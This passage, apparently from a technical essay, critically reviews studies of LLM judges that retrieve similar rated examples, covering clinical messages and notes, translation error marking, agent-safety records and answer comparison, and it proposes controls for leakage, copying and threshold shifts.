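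To compare the physician's ranking with the program's, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the program ranks five precedents A, B, C, D, E. The physician ranks them C, A, B, D, E, perhaps because the patient in C took the same drug. The rankings disagree on two of the ten pairs, A and C and B and C, and agree on the other eight, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

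The average tau in the study was 0.77, which means the program and the physician disagreed on only slightly more than one pair in ten. This is good agreement, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the precedents before the physician ranked them. A physician who saw them in the program's order might have left most of them in place.

Leakage could also have raised tau. If the test message was among the five and both rankings put it first, they would automatically agree on four of the ten pairs, and tau would average 0.4 even if the other four messages were ranked at random. But if the physician scored whole sets, eight of them were unhelpful, which would be strange if every set had included the clinician's actual reply. This is some evidence that the search excluded the test message, though it's far from proof.

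The ranking also can't show whether the program missed better precedents, because the physician saw only the five it returned. A stronger test would shuffle those five together with five from another embedding model and five random messages to the same physician. If the random messages also seemed useful, much of the benefit would come from the filter. If the other model's results seemed more useful, the builder should consider switching to that model.

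Even an excellent search doesn't show that the judge improves. A precedent that a physician finds useful may tell the judge nothing new, or the judge may fail to use it, as RAEC's judge sometimes did with workflow violations. Tian and colleagues measured a similar gap in question answering. They defined the utility of retrieved passages as the relative change in the quality of the answer:

utility = (quality with passages − quality without) / quality without

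They then compared utility with human judgments of the passages' relevance. The correlation was positive but small, and it weakened as the model received more passages. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on 2,724 questions, with the model and the prompts held fixed. Passages that rank low for relevance can still improve a model's answers substantially, according to *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

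A builder can make the same comparison for a judge, although judging a draft is a different task from answering a question. For each message, the builder would record whether a physician found the precedents useful and whether the precedents brought the judge's labels closer to the reference labels. Fifty-six messages would probably be too few for this comparison, since as few as eight might have unhelpful precedents.

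## Testing whether similarity is what helps

In the test of RAEC, the judge with precedents had more text in its prompt than the baseline judge, and that text resembled the case. Chen and colleagues ran none of the controls that could separate the effects of these two differences. If five fixed examples worked as well as five similar ones, a clinic wouldn't need the archive, the search program or most of the precautions against leakage.

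### Four explanations and their controls

Past cases may supply a local standard, which the judge works out from the verdicts and applies to the new draft.

The past cases may also shift the judge's threshold for flagging. After reading five drafts that a physician marked as faulty, the judge may flag more drafts of every kind. This would raise its score if it had been too lenient, but an instruction to be stricter might do the same.

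Contrast is another possibility, as in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where near-copies of a request changed the model's decisions even without their recorded decisions.

The judge may instead copy the labels of the similar cases. If four of five similar drafts are labelled "missed safety-net instruction", the judge can repeat that label without checking whether the new draft has the same fault.

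Each explanation has a control that tests it:

| Explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Local standard | Similar examples with shuffled verdicts | The gain disappears |
| Shifted threshold | Random examples with the same share of faulty drafts | Random examples help about as much as similar ones |
| Contrast | Similar examples without verdicts | Most of the gain remains |
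| Copying | A nearest-neighbour vote with no language model | The vote does about as well as the judge, and the two make the same mistakes |

The majority-vote control needs only the search program, which finds the five rated examples nearest to the new case and returns their majority verdict. The other controls are extra runs of the same judge on the same test cases.

The effect of shuffling verdicts depends on which cases they are shuffled among. Suppose four of the five retrieved drafts are faulty. If the builder shuffles the verdicts among those five, four will still be "faulty", so a judge that copies the majority will return the same answer as before. A judge that was working out a rule will do worse, because the verdicts no longer match the drafts. Shuffling verdicts across the whole archive would disrupt both judges, so running both versions helps to distinguish copying from working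 out a rule.

Precedents have no verdicts to shuffle or vote on, but the judge can still copy loosely, by marking the draft wrong for lacking anything in the clinicians' replies. The builder can test whether similar messages help more than random ones, and can also pair each similar message with the reply to a different message. If mismatched replies help as much as the real ones, the judge isn't learning local practice from the precedents.

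### When copying and judging give different verdicts

Most test cases can't reveal whether a judge is copying, because copying and careful judging usually lead to the same answer. The informative cases are those in which the new draft differs from its neighbours. Here are three versions of the lisinopril case, in which the physician's rule is that the draft must warn about swelling:

| New draft | Verdicts on the five nearest drafts | Copying the majority | Applying the rule |
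|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the warning | 4 faulty, 1 sound | Flag | Pass |
| Lacks the warning | 1 faulty, 4 sound | Pass | Flag |
| Lacks the warning | 4 faulty, 1 sound | Flag | Flag |

The situation in the top row could easily occur after a hospital fixes its drafting model, because the archive would still be full of the old model's mistakes. The situation in the middle row is more dangerous, because copying would let a faulty draft through.

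A better search wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Embeddings capture the topic of a text well but can miss a small difference that reverses its meaning. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) gives the example of "No meat" and "Meat included", which had very similar embeddings because both contain the word "meat". Two drafts about a cough that differ only in one sentence about swelling would also have similar embeddings.

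Overall accuracy can hide copying. Suppose the neighbour vote is right on 80 of 100 test drafts, and two judges are each right on 85. The first judge is right on all 80 of the drafts that the vote gets right and on 5 of the other 20, so it adds little to the vote and is probably copying it. The second is right on 70 of the 80 and on 15 of the 20. It makes some mistakes that the vote doesn't, but it's clearly reading the drafts. Anyone testing a judge with rated examples should report its accuracy separately for the drafts the vote gets right and those the vote gets wrong.

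A vote among the nearest neighbours can be a strong baseline. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) found mismatched image captions by comparing each image and caption with their nearest neighbours, without asking a language model for a verdict. Across eight datasets, it detected labelling errors better than twelve other methods. If a program that only compares neighbours finds most of the errors, a judge that sees the same neighbours must do noticeably better to justify its cost.

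*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily language models copy labels from their prompts. Models were asked to name the emotions in a text that also appeared, already labeled, among the examples in the prompt. When that label was random, GPT-3.5, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B often did not repeat it. Their answers were closer to the human labels, which they hadn't seen, than to the random ones in the prompt. Smaller models copied the random labels more.

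This is reassuring about absurd labels, but less so about plausible ones. Chochlakis and colleagues expected the model to copy a label from the prompt whenever it already rated that label fairly likely, even if it would have chosen another. A random emotion is often obviously wrong, but "missed safety-net instruction" rarely is for a brief reply about a new drug. Copying is therefore most likely in borderline cases, where a clinic would most want a second opinion. Yao and colleagues likewise found their large effect of recorded decisions on requests about which the model was already uncertain.

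### Specialist AutoMQM

The strongest early controlled test comes from machine translation. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces a judge called Specialist AutoMQM. It imitates Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a human evaluation method in which professional raters mark each part of a translation that contains an error and record the error's type and severity.

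The judge relies on the fact that researchers test translation systems on the same sentences year after year. When a new system translates a sentence, human ratings of other systems' translations of that sentence often exist already. To judge the new translation, a program collects all of these, puts them in the prompt with the errors that the rater marked, and asks a language model to mark the errors in the new one:

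errors in new translation = Judge(rated translations of the same sentence by systems 1 to N, the sentence, the new translation)

Finkelstein and colleagues used data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) for 2023 and 2024, with 12 to 17 translation systems per language pair. They treated each system in turn as the new one and removed its ratings from the examples shown to the judge. In the 2023 data, the judge saw 11 rated translations of each English–German sentence and 14 of each Chinese–English sentence. In most of the data, a single rater had marked all the translations of a sentence.

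They compared this judge with two controls that used the same number of rated examples. In "shuffled sources", they shuffled the examples so that each test translation came with ratings of assorted sentences. In "fixed, different source", all the examples were translations of one other sentence, marked by the same rater as the test translation. The score is F1, from 0 to 100, calculated over the characters that the judge and the rater marked as faulty, with half credit when the judge got the severity wrong.

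| Rated examples in the prompt | WMT 2023 | WMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, same rater (Specialist) | 51.59 | 35.59 |
| Shuffled sources | 34.65 | 24.46 |
| Fixed, different source, same rater | 27.06 | 19.96 |

For comparison, XCOMET, a model trained on human ratings, scored 33.50 and 16.23. The pattern was much the same with other judge models. On the 2023 data, GPT-4o's score rose from 33.58 with shuffled examples to 48.32 with same-sentence examples for English–German, and from 38.38 to 56.78 for Chinese–English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar gains.

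These controls rule out a general benefit from having examples in the prompt. They also show that ratings by the right person aren't enough if they're for the wrong sentence. But the main comparison didn't include the same model without examples, so it doesn't show whether the unrelated examples helped or hurt.

Oddly, "fixed, different source" did worse than "shuffled sources", even though it had the advantage of the same rater. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that shuffling sometimes left an example from the right sentence in the prompt. That can't have happened often, because by their description the Chinese–English test set has about 180 sentences, so 14 shuffled examples would include the right one less than a tenth of the time. It seems more likely that 11 or 14 translations of one unrelated sentence contain much the same errors, so they show the judge fewer kinds of error to look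 for. The drop was almost entirely in recall, which is consistent with this explanation.

Performance improved with more examples, up to 7 for English–German and 12 for Chinese–English, and 3 were enough to beat XCOMET. Adding ratings of other sentences to those of the same sentence slightly lowered the score.

#### Was the judge copying?

Different systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, so a judge could score well by looking for old errors in the new translation. Finkelstein and colleagues built a program called the Parrot that does only this. Whenever the new translation contains a stretch of text that the rater marked in an example, it marks that text as an error.

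The Parrot scored 27.59 for English–German and 36.52 for Chinese–English, while the Specialist judge scored 45.71 and 57.47. The Parrot also did slightly worse than the judge with shuffled examples. It marked many stretches of text as errors when they were fine in their new context, and it missed errors that no earlier system had made. For Chinese–English, its recall was 38.3% and its precision was 34.9%, compared with 61.4% and 54.1% for the Specialist.

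In another test, they deleted from the examples every error that also occurred in the new translation. They also deleted any translation identical to the new one, a form of leakage that affected about 5% of the examples. The judge's score fell to 38.32 for English–German, where it kept about half of its advantage over shuffled examples, and to 50.72 for Chinese–English, where it kept about two-thirds. The test is strict because the deleted errors are real ones that a careful reader would also use.

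Some of what remains may still be copying with small changes. Even after the deletions, about two-thirds of the errors that the judge reported matched, contained or were part of an error in the examples. Finkelstein and colleagues interpret this as the judge adapting the examples to new wording. That's plausible, but the overlap also means that the judge mostly reported errors where earlier systems had gone wrong.

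The judge became more selective with more examples. The researchers compared the errors reported only by a version that saw 3 examples with those reported only by a version that saw 11. Of the errors reported only by the 3-example version, 4,142 exactly matched an error in the full set of 11 examples. The 11-example version had only 2,327 such matches, even though it had seen all 11 examples. It had apparently learned when not to flag words from examples in which the same words were acceptable.

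#### Whose standard did the judge learn?

Other raters had also marked the 2023 translations, so Finkelstein and colleagues could keep the sentences the same and change only who rated the examples. With examples from a different rater, the judge lost its advantage, scoring 30.80 for English–German and 38.83 for Chinese–English, about the same as with shuffled examples. The judge had learned from the original examples what one person would mark in a particular sentence.

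The other rater's examples may still have been useful. Two human raters scored only 34.91 and 38.68 against each other on the same scale, so a judge that imitated the second rater perfectly would have scored no higher against the first. A higher score, such as the Specialist's 57.47, shows that the judge can predict one rater's habits, but not that it finds more real errors than people do.

The English–Spanish data from 2024 happen to provide a check, because different people rated translations of the same sentence. Finkelstein and colleagues report an F1 of 26.58 for the judge with same-sentence examples and 26.12 with shuffled ones. However, they list exactly the same F1, precision and recall for shuffled examples in English–German, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake. Their overall average implies that the Spanish figure should be about 20.8. The gain for Spanish was therefore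 either about 0.5 points or 5.8, and either way it was smaller than for any other language pair. When they asked the judge for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a list of errors, same-sentence examples improved its ranking of English–Spanish translations by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for English–German.

For a clinic, this suggests recording who rated each example and, where possible, testing the judge against a different physician's labels. If Dr. A supplies both the rated examples and the reference labels, the judge may improve by learning Dr. A's preferences. That's useful if Dr. A sets the clinic's standard, but not if Dr. A was chosen only for being available.

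The "similar" examples in this comparison all had the same source sentence as the test case, which is a bigger limitation for guardrails than for translation. A hospital could find such examples when testing a new drafting model on 200 messages for which physicians have already rated older drafts, but a live guardrail couldn't, because nobody has rated a draft for a message that has just arrived. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that experts compared in pairs, same-question examples were not significantly better than shuffled ones. The shuffled examples had already brought the judge above the level at which the experts agreed with one another, so there was little room to measure an improvement.

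### Later work on translation

More recent results suggest that similarity matters less. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked professional linguists to mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations, then tested how the choice of examples affected a GPT-5.2 judge. With detailed instructions and no examples, the judge's F1 was 39.3. Examples from an earlier WMT evaluation lowered it to 37.0, and examples marked by a single expert left it about the same, at 38.8. F1 improved reliably only with examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on.

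Popov and colleagues conclude that noisy examples can mislead the judge about what counts as an error. The WMT annotators also marked far fewer errors than the linguists did, and found only 12.3% of the errors in the linguists' annotations. Their examples could therefore also teach the judge to be lenient, even if every error they marked was correct.

One example gave unstable results, but two, four and eight performed about equally well. The best results came from choosing examples to cover as many types and severities of error as possible. The judge saw the same two examples, chosen this way, for every translation, without any search. This raised F1 from 39.3 to 44.8, close to the experts' agreement with one another (45.5).

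Popov and colleagues then tried the two English–Russian examples on other languages, and compared them with two examples in the language pair under test. The Russian examples did at least as well:

| Examples | English–German F1 | Chinese–English F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Two in the same language pair | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| Two from English–Russian | 39.2 | 50.0 |

This is a weak test of similarity, because two translations in the same language pair may have nothing else in common. The experts had also prepared the Russian examples more carefully, which could have hidden a benefit from matching the language pair. But the test shows that a near match on an obvious feature can matter less than the quality of the ratings.

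The same experiment illustrates a shifted threshold. For English–German, the Russian examples raised the judge's recall from 35.4% to 41.5% and lowered its precision from 43.2% to 37.1%, so F1 barely changed. In all five language pairs outside the English–Russian data, the judge flagged more errors, which raised recall but lowered precision. Reporting only recall would have made the examples look helpful in all five pairs, but F1 fell in the three where the human annotators had marked few errors.

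There is also some evidence that contrast helps. *COMET-poly* (2025) modified COMET, a trained model that scores translations, to also take a second, unscored translation of the same sentence. The model's agreement with human scores rose from 0.125 to 0.174 when the second translation was good and to 0.172 when it was bad. The second translation seems to have helped by giving the model something to compare against, since it had no score to copy and its quality hardly mattered. A prompted judge may use such a comparison differently from a trained model, though.

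Some developers teach the model their standard by fine-tuning it, so they don't have to choose which examples to show. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google Translate's entry to the 2025 WMT evaluation, which used the open model Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned to find faulty stretches of text, with no examples in the prompt. A clinic would need many more rated drafts to fine-tune a model than to fill a prompt with examples.

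### DA-RAC

DA-RAC, a method from Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, is closer to a guardrail's situation because it retrieves examples that are similar to the new case but about different inputs. The judge picks the better of two answers to a question, and each retrieved example shows which answer people preferred in that case.

Wu and colleagues measure the distance between two questions in two ways. One is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other compares their logical structure. The program turns each question into a small graph, in which links stand for causes, contrasts and conditions, and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other (the graph edit distance). It then combines the two:

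distance = α × (1 − cosine similarity) + (1 − α) × graph edit distance

With α at 0.5, both parts get equal weight, but the structural part could still easily dominate. As the formula stands, a single change to a graph adds as much distance as a cosine similarity of 0 between two texts.

The program takes the five nearest examples and assigns each a weight:

weight of example i = exp(−λ × distance of i) / sum of exp(−λ × distance) over all five

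The weights add up to 1, and λ controls how quickly they fall with distance. At λ = 1, the setting that Wu and colleagues used, examples at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 get weights of about 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%. In the main experiment, the weights only determined the order of the examples in the prompt. Sorting by distance would have given the same order, so the weighting formula can't have contributed to the judge's accuracy. (The researchers also use the weights for a separate score, which estimates how hard a case is from whether an ordinary judge got its neighbours right. They propose sending ambiguous cases to people.)

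They tested two judge models on 50 cases, with three runs each:

| Examples in the prompt | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar (DA-RAC) | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Fixed, chosen to be diverse | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Fixed, chosen at random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Fixed, close to the average question | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |

Similar examples appear to help both models a lot, but most of the gain with gpt-5.1, the newer and stronger model, didn't depend on similarity. Diverse examples raised its accuracy by 8 points. Similar examples added another 4 points, or two cases out of 50, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.149). Random examples made gpt-4o-mini substantially worse but left gpt-5.1 slightly better off than no examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant context actively misleads a judge, but the gpt-5.1 results don't support such a general claim.

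With only fifty cases, a judge that gets 46 right has a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 81% to 97%. The three runs do little to narrow this interval because they repeat the same cases with the same examples, so they capture only the judge's own inconsistency. The "random" condition used a single random set of five examples, and a different set might have given gpt-4o-mini 45% or 65%. Finkelstein and colleagues handled this better by averaging their 2023 controls over ten random draws.

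The bigger problem is that this dataset leaks the correct answer, which is always 0. A nearest-neighbour vote would score 100%, so the usual control for copying can't distinguish a good judge from a useless one here.

Simple copying doesn't explain all the results, however. If gpt-4o-mini had just repeated the label in its prompt, random examples would have worked as well as similar ones, because they were also all labeled zero. But it scored only 52% with random examples. The experiment still can't rule out that a model copies more readily from examples that resemble the case it is judging, which would produce the pattern in the table.

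Wu and colleagues say the label is always 0 because people labelled the whole dataset, but human labelling wouldn't make the first answer the better one every time. Perhaps whoever compiled the data put the preferred answer first. If the label instead records something other than the preference, the reported accuracy measures only how often the judge answered 0.

The researchers could settle most of this by swapping the two answers in a random half of the cases, in both the archive and the test set, and changing the labels to match. Always answering 0 would then score about 50%, and so would a neighbour vote if similar questions were no more likely than others to share a label. If similar examples still gave the judge a 20-point advantage, copying would be a poor explanation.

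The evidence for the structural distance is also thin. Wu and colleagues report that it identifies 91 of 480 test cases in which questions look alike on the surface but differ in their logic. They say fixed examples fail on such cases, but they cite only the overall accuracy figures from the 50-case experiment. They don't compare the judge's accuracy with and without the structural part.

### One scored example

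Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, ran a larger and simpler experiment with 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test for judges in which each question has one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the good answer gets the highest score with no tie. The good answer always comes first in this dataset too, but the judge can't use the order because it sees one answer at a time.

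The researchers added one scored example, which they call calibration context, to the prompt. In most versions, the example was a random question from the same broad category, such as mathematics or safety, paired with a good answer, a bad answer or both. As a control, they used an example from a different category. The judge was GPT-5.4, which they ran either once per answer or eight times with the scores averaged.

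| Scored example | One run | Average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad, same category | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Examples from the same category were no better than examples from another one. Lail and Markham think that the example helps the judge use the scale consistently and conveys nothing specific to the category. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the gains in a single run were 0.7 to 2.1 points and the margin of error on the baseline alone was 2.1 points. The gains disappeared when scores were averaged over eight runs, probably because averaging had already removed the inconsistency that an example might reduce.

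The experiment provides little evidence about local standards, because the scores in the examples came from GPT-5.4 itself. Seeing its own past scores can make the judge more consistent, but it can't show the judge what people think. A category such as "safety" also covers a much wider range of cases than the five nearest neighbours in an archive.

Still, the results suggest that any study of retrieved cases should compare retrieval with two inexpensive alternatives, a better instruction and repeated runs of the judge. In one run, adding one sentence on what to look for in each category raised the judge's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%, a larger gain than any scored example produced. Repetition raised accuracy by almost 10 points at five times the cost. A clinic can do without the archive if retrieval helps less than running the baseline judge a few more times.

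### A mathematical argument for similar examples

*Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the most direct case for similarity. Its method, SAGE, checks labels that a language model has assigned, such as the category of a document or the caption of a photo. SAGE shows the judge a few examples that are close in meaning before it scores a label. The researchers report that this consistently improves error detection in text generation, image captioning and classification. They also report a proof that it works because similar examples raise the scores of correct answers and lower those of wrong ones.

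No such proof could cover every possible set of neighbours. If most of the neighbours have the wrong answer for the new case, as in the top row of the lisinopril table, a judge that follows them will lower the score of a correct answer. Similar examples reliably help only where similar cases tend to have the same correct answer. That's often true when sorting documents, since two articles about a football match both belong under sport. It's less obviously true of errors in drafts, because the same patient question can receive a good reply or a bad one.

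Before running any judge, a builder with rated examples can check whether similar drafts tend to have the same verdict. The builder finds each example's nearest neighbour in the archive and counts how often the two verdicts match. If 20% of drafts are faulty, the verdicts of two drafts picked at random will match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). If nearest neighbours also match about 68% of the time, their verdicts are almost no help in predicting the new draft's verdict. Any benefit from showing them would then have to come from contrast, a shifted threshold, or a rule that the judge works out by reading the drafts.

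## Results on clinical notes, agent safety and other tasks

The translation judges had ratings of the sentence they were judging, which a live guardrail never has. Studies of clinical notes and of AI agents are closer to a guardrail's situation because they retrieved cases about other patients or other events. Both also compared similar examples with random ones.

### Errors planted in clinical notes

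Ahmed and colleagues used MEDEC, a public collection of 3,848 short clinical texts. Most follow the style of medical board exam questions, and the rest are real hospital notes with patients' identities removed. Clinically trained annotators left some texts unchanged and inserted one error into each of the others, for example by changing a diagnosis from one heart condition to another. The judge had to detect whether a text contained an error (the error flag) and identify the wrong sentence (the error sentence).

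These errors came from annotators, not from an AI system. Each one is a wrong statement, so the study can't show whether examples help a judge notice a missing warning. However, the reference labels don't depend on one physician's opinion, because the annotators recorded where they put each error.

The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 925 texts, of which 475 contained an error. The judge saw no examples, random examples or the examples most similar to the new text. Each example was a rated one, with the faulty sentence marked and corrected if there was one. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

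| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy of error flags | Accuracy of error sentences | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 65.7% | 27.7% |
| One random | 70.2% | 66.7% | 26.9% |
| One similar | 71.7% | 68.1% | 25.2% |
| Ten random | 71.2% | 67.0% | 24.4% |
| Ten similar | 72.9% | 70.4% | 21.1% |

(The false-positive rate is the share of sound texts that the judge flags, or 1 minus the specificity.)

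GPT-4.1 did better with ten similar examples than with ten random ones because it raised fewer false alarms. These fell from 110 to 95 among the 450 sound texts. Similar examples didn't help it catch more faulty texts. Ahmed and colleagues report recall separately for each type of error, and their figures add up to 320 of the 475 faulty texts flagged with random examples and 319 with similar ones. With similar examples, the judge identified the faulty sentence slightly more often, in 296 texts instead of 288.

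The paper's abstract claims a larger gain, a 5–10% increase in recall for error sentences. According to the counts, recall rose by 1.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 for GPT-5. The claimed range fits accuracy better, because accuracy also gives credit for leaving sound texts alone. In relative terms, accuracy on error sentences rose by 5% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for GPT-4o.

GPT-5 behaved very differently from GPT-4.1, but similar examples helped it in the same way. It flagged 455 of the 475 faulty texts with random examples and 451 with similar ones. Judging from its overall accuracy, it also flagged about 55% of the sound texts with random examples and 48% with similar ones. Ahmed and colleagues recommend GPT-5 where a missed error matters more than a false alarm, but a clinic would have to accept flags on about half of its sound notes.

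A more lenient threshold can't explain these results, because it would have made both models miss more real errors. Ahmed and colleagues think the judge learned from similar error-free texts what correct notes look like. With random examples, models sometimes "corrected" routine statements, such as one that a patient had started on lisinopril. Their explanation is plausible, since 44% of the texts in the archive were error-free. Running the judge with only error-free examples, then with only faulty ones, would test it.

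All nine models did better with similar examples than with random ones, by 0.3 to 3.4 points on error flags and 0.5 to 5.8 points on error sentences. That consistency is encouraging, but all nine may have received the same random examples, and a single unhelpful set could then have lowered every model's score with random examples.

The choice of embedding model mattered as much as the choice between similar and random examples. Ahmed and colleagues also report GPT-4.1's results with the three embedding models they rejected. On error flags, similar examples chosen with all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model in RAEC, gave 69.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for random examples. The two medical embedding models also did worse than random examples, at 70.5% and 71.1%. On error sentences, similar examples did at least slightly better than random ones with all three models.

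The study also doesn't test an archive of a hospital's own notes. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples help with a hospital's abbreviations and phrasing. But they built their archive from the training texts, which are all exam-style, so the judge never saw another note from the hospital whose notes it was checking.

### Past verdicts with written reasoning

*AgentAuditor* describes a judge for AI agents, which are language models that can act, for instance by sending email or running code. The judge reads a record of what an agent did and labels it safe or unsafe. Like the clinical-note judge, it sees rated examples, but each one comes with an explanation of its verdict. The system works in three stages:

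1. A language model reads every record in the collection and notes the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. The system stores an embedding of the record and of each of these features.
2. The system groups similar records and picks the most typical one from each group. The model then sees the human verdict on each chosen record and writes out reasoning that leads to it.
3. For a new record, the system finds the eight stored records with the most similar content, ranks them again by their features, and shows the judge the top three with their reasoning.

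The same model does all of this, so people contribute only the verdicts. Because the model is given the verdict before it writes the reasoning, it may produce a convincing argument that has little to do with the annotator's reasons.

The researchers tested the system on R-Judge, an existing set of 564 records, and on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 that they built. ASSEBench has 817 records about security, meaning deliberate attacks on an agent, and 1,476 about safety, meaning harm that an agent causes without being attacked. Human experts labelled every record. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model from the winter of 2024–25, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1% on R-Judge, from 72.3% to 93.2% on the security records and from 67.8% to 90.9% on the safety records. The other nine models improved too.

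A series of tests on R-Judge shows how much each part contributed:

| What the Gemini judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 81.2% |
| No examples, but an instruction to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| Three similar examples without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three random examples with reasoning | 82.8% |
| The fourth to sixth most similar, with reasoning | 91.3% |
| The three most similar, with reasoning | 96.1% |
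| All the stored examples, with reasoning | 72.0% |

Choosing examples by similarity and including their reasoning each added very little alone, but together they added almost 15 points. Showing the judge all 24 examples in the store made it perform worse than showing it none. These results support using a short list of close matches, and they suggest that a label alone does not make clear which feature of the old case mattered.

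#### Learning a strict or lenient standard

The researchers made two sets of labels, one strict and one lenient, for records that the annotators found ambiguous. With both sets, it is possible to test directly whether a judge can pick up a local standard from examples.

Under the lenient labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too harsh without examples. It caught 99.3% of the unsafe records, but only 60.2% of its flags were right. Examples raised its precision to 74.5% and lowered its recall only to 97.4%. Gemini was too lenient without examples, with perfect precision but a recall of 55.3%. Examples raised its recall to 95.0% and lowered its precision to 84.8%. Examples therefore shifted the two judges in opposite directions, which a single instruction to be stricter or more lenient could not have done.

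The gain depends heavily on correct labels. When the researchers reversed 6 of the 24 stored verdicts, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 96.1% to 83.3%, two points above the judge with no examples. With 12 reversed, the judge did worse than it had without examples. Reversing a quarter of the labels therefore removed most of the gain, although the researchers call this result excellent robustness. Accuracy fell to a similar level, 82.7%, when one of the three examples contained forged, misleading reasoning.

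A clinic's labels could easily be that noisy. Two physicians who reviewed the same MEDEC texts agreed on the error flag only 69% of the time.

#### How far to trust the figures

The score of 96.1% is probably higher than a builder would get without trying every setting on the test set. The researchers compared several settings on R-Judge, and the ones used for this score ranked at or near the top in each comparison. Accuracy was 87.0% with a different way of grouping the records but the same number of stored examples. It was 93.6% with the same embedding model but 768 numbers per text instead of 512.

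There is also a small sign that stored records leaked into the test. The researchers write that they left these records out, which would leave 540 of the 564 on R-Judge. But the scores of 96.1% and 81.2%, which they report to two decimals, match whole numbers of records out of 564 and not out of 540. If the 24 stored records were included and the judge got them all right, removing them would lower its accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.9%.

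One of the other gains looks like a copying mistake. With examples, QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5 32B have identical scores on all four measures on R-Judge, including an accuracy of 95.57%. A separate comparison of running costs gives Qwen 2.5 32B an accuracy of 79.08%, which would make its gain about 4 points instead of 20.

The most useful test took its examples from a different dataset than the records being judged. With examples from R-Judge, the Gemini judge reached 86.1% on ASSEBench's safety records, compared with 67.8% without examples and 90.9% with examples from ASSEBench itself. On the security records, the three figures were 85.1%, 72.3% and 93.2%. Most of the gain therefore remained with examples from another dataset, which apparently can still be similar enough to help.

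The researchers also claim human-level accuracy. Experts who had not helped to build ASSEBench labelled 50 records from each of six datasets. On average, they matched the reference labels 95.7% of the time on R-Judge, 94.3% on ASSEBench's security records and 94.0% on its safety records. The Gemini judge was level with the experts on R-Judge and one other dataset, about one percentage point behind on the security records, and 3 to 4 points behind on the remaining three datasets. The judge's figures here come from the paper's main results, because the columns in its comparison with people seem to be in the wrong order. The experts' scores come from small samples and the judge's from full datasets, so small differences mean little.

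For a builder with few labels, the main attraction of retrieval is that it needed only 24 verdicts on R-Judge. ShieldAgent, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on 4,000 labelled records, was still more accurate on that benchmark than Qwen 2.5 7B with retrieved examples, at 81.4% against 75.3%. The examples also make each judgment slower. QwQ-32B needed about twice as much computing time to judge R-Judge's records with them as without them.

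### Clinical summaries and the cost of random examples

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* provides the main evidence that showing a judge examples can make it worse. Seven physicians scored AI-written summaries of patients' records on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The researchers compared the physicians' median scores with a judge's on 40 test summaries, mainly using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 means perfect agreement.

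| Judge | Number of examples | ICC without examples | ICC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 5 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1 | 0.733 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.332 | 0.004 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 5 | 0.803 | 0.818 |

The researchers drew the examples at random from 160 other summaries. They tried one, three and five examples and kept the number that worked best for each model, so the losses probably didn't come from using too many or too few examples.

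Only Llama's loss is clearly large. For GPT-4o, the 95% intervals largely overlap (0.663 to 0.784 without examples and 0.622 to 0.758 with them). Its score fell on this measure but rose from 0.771 to 0.809 on Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement. Examples seem to have made little difference to GPT-4o and Mixtral, helped o3-mini slightly if at all, and made the smallest model much worse.

Prompt length may be part of the reason. A prompt without examples was already about 4,800 words long, because the judge needs the patient's notes as well as the summary. Adding five examples raised the cost of a GPT-4o judgment from 3 to 10 cents, so they must have made the prompt much longer. Examples of portal messages would be far shorter.

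These results are evidence that adding examples can do harm, but not direct evidence against retrieval, since the judges never saw similar cases. Two of the nine models that Ahmed and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also flagged errors about a point less accurately with ten random examples than with none.

### Grading students' work

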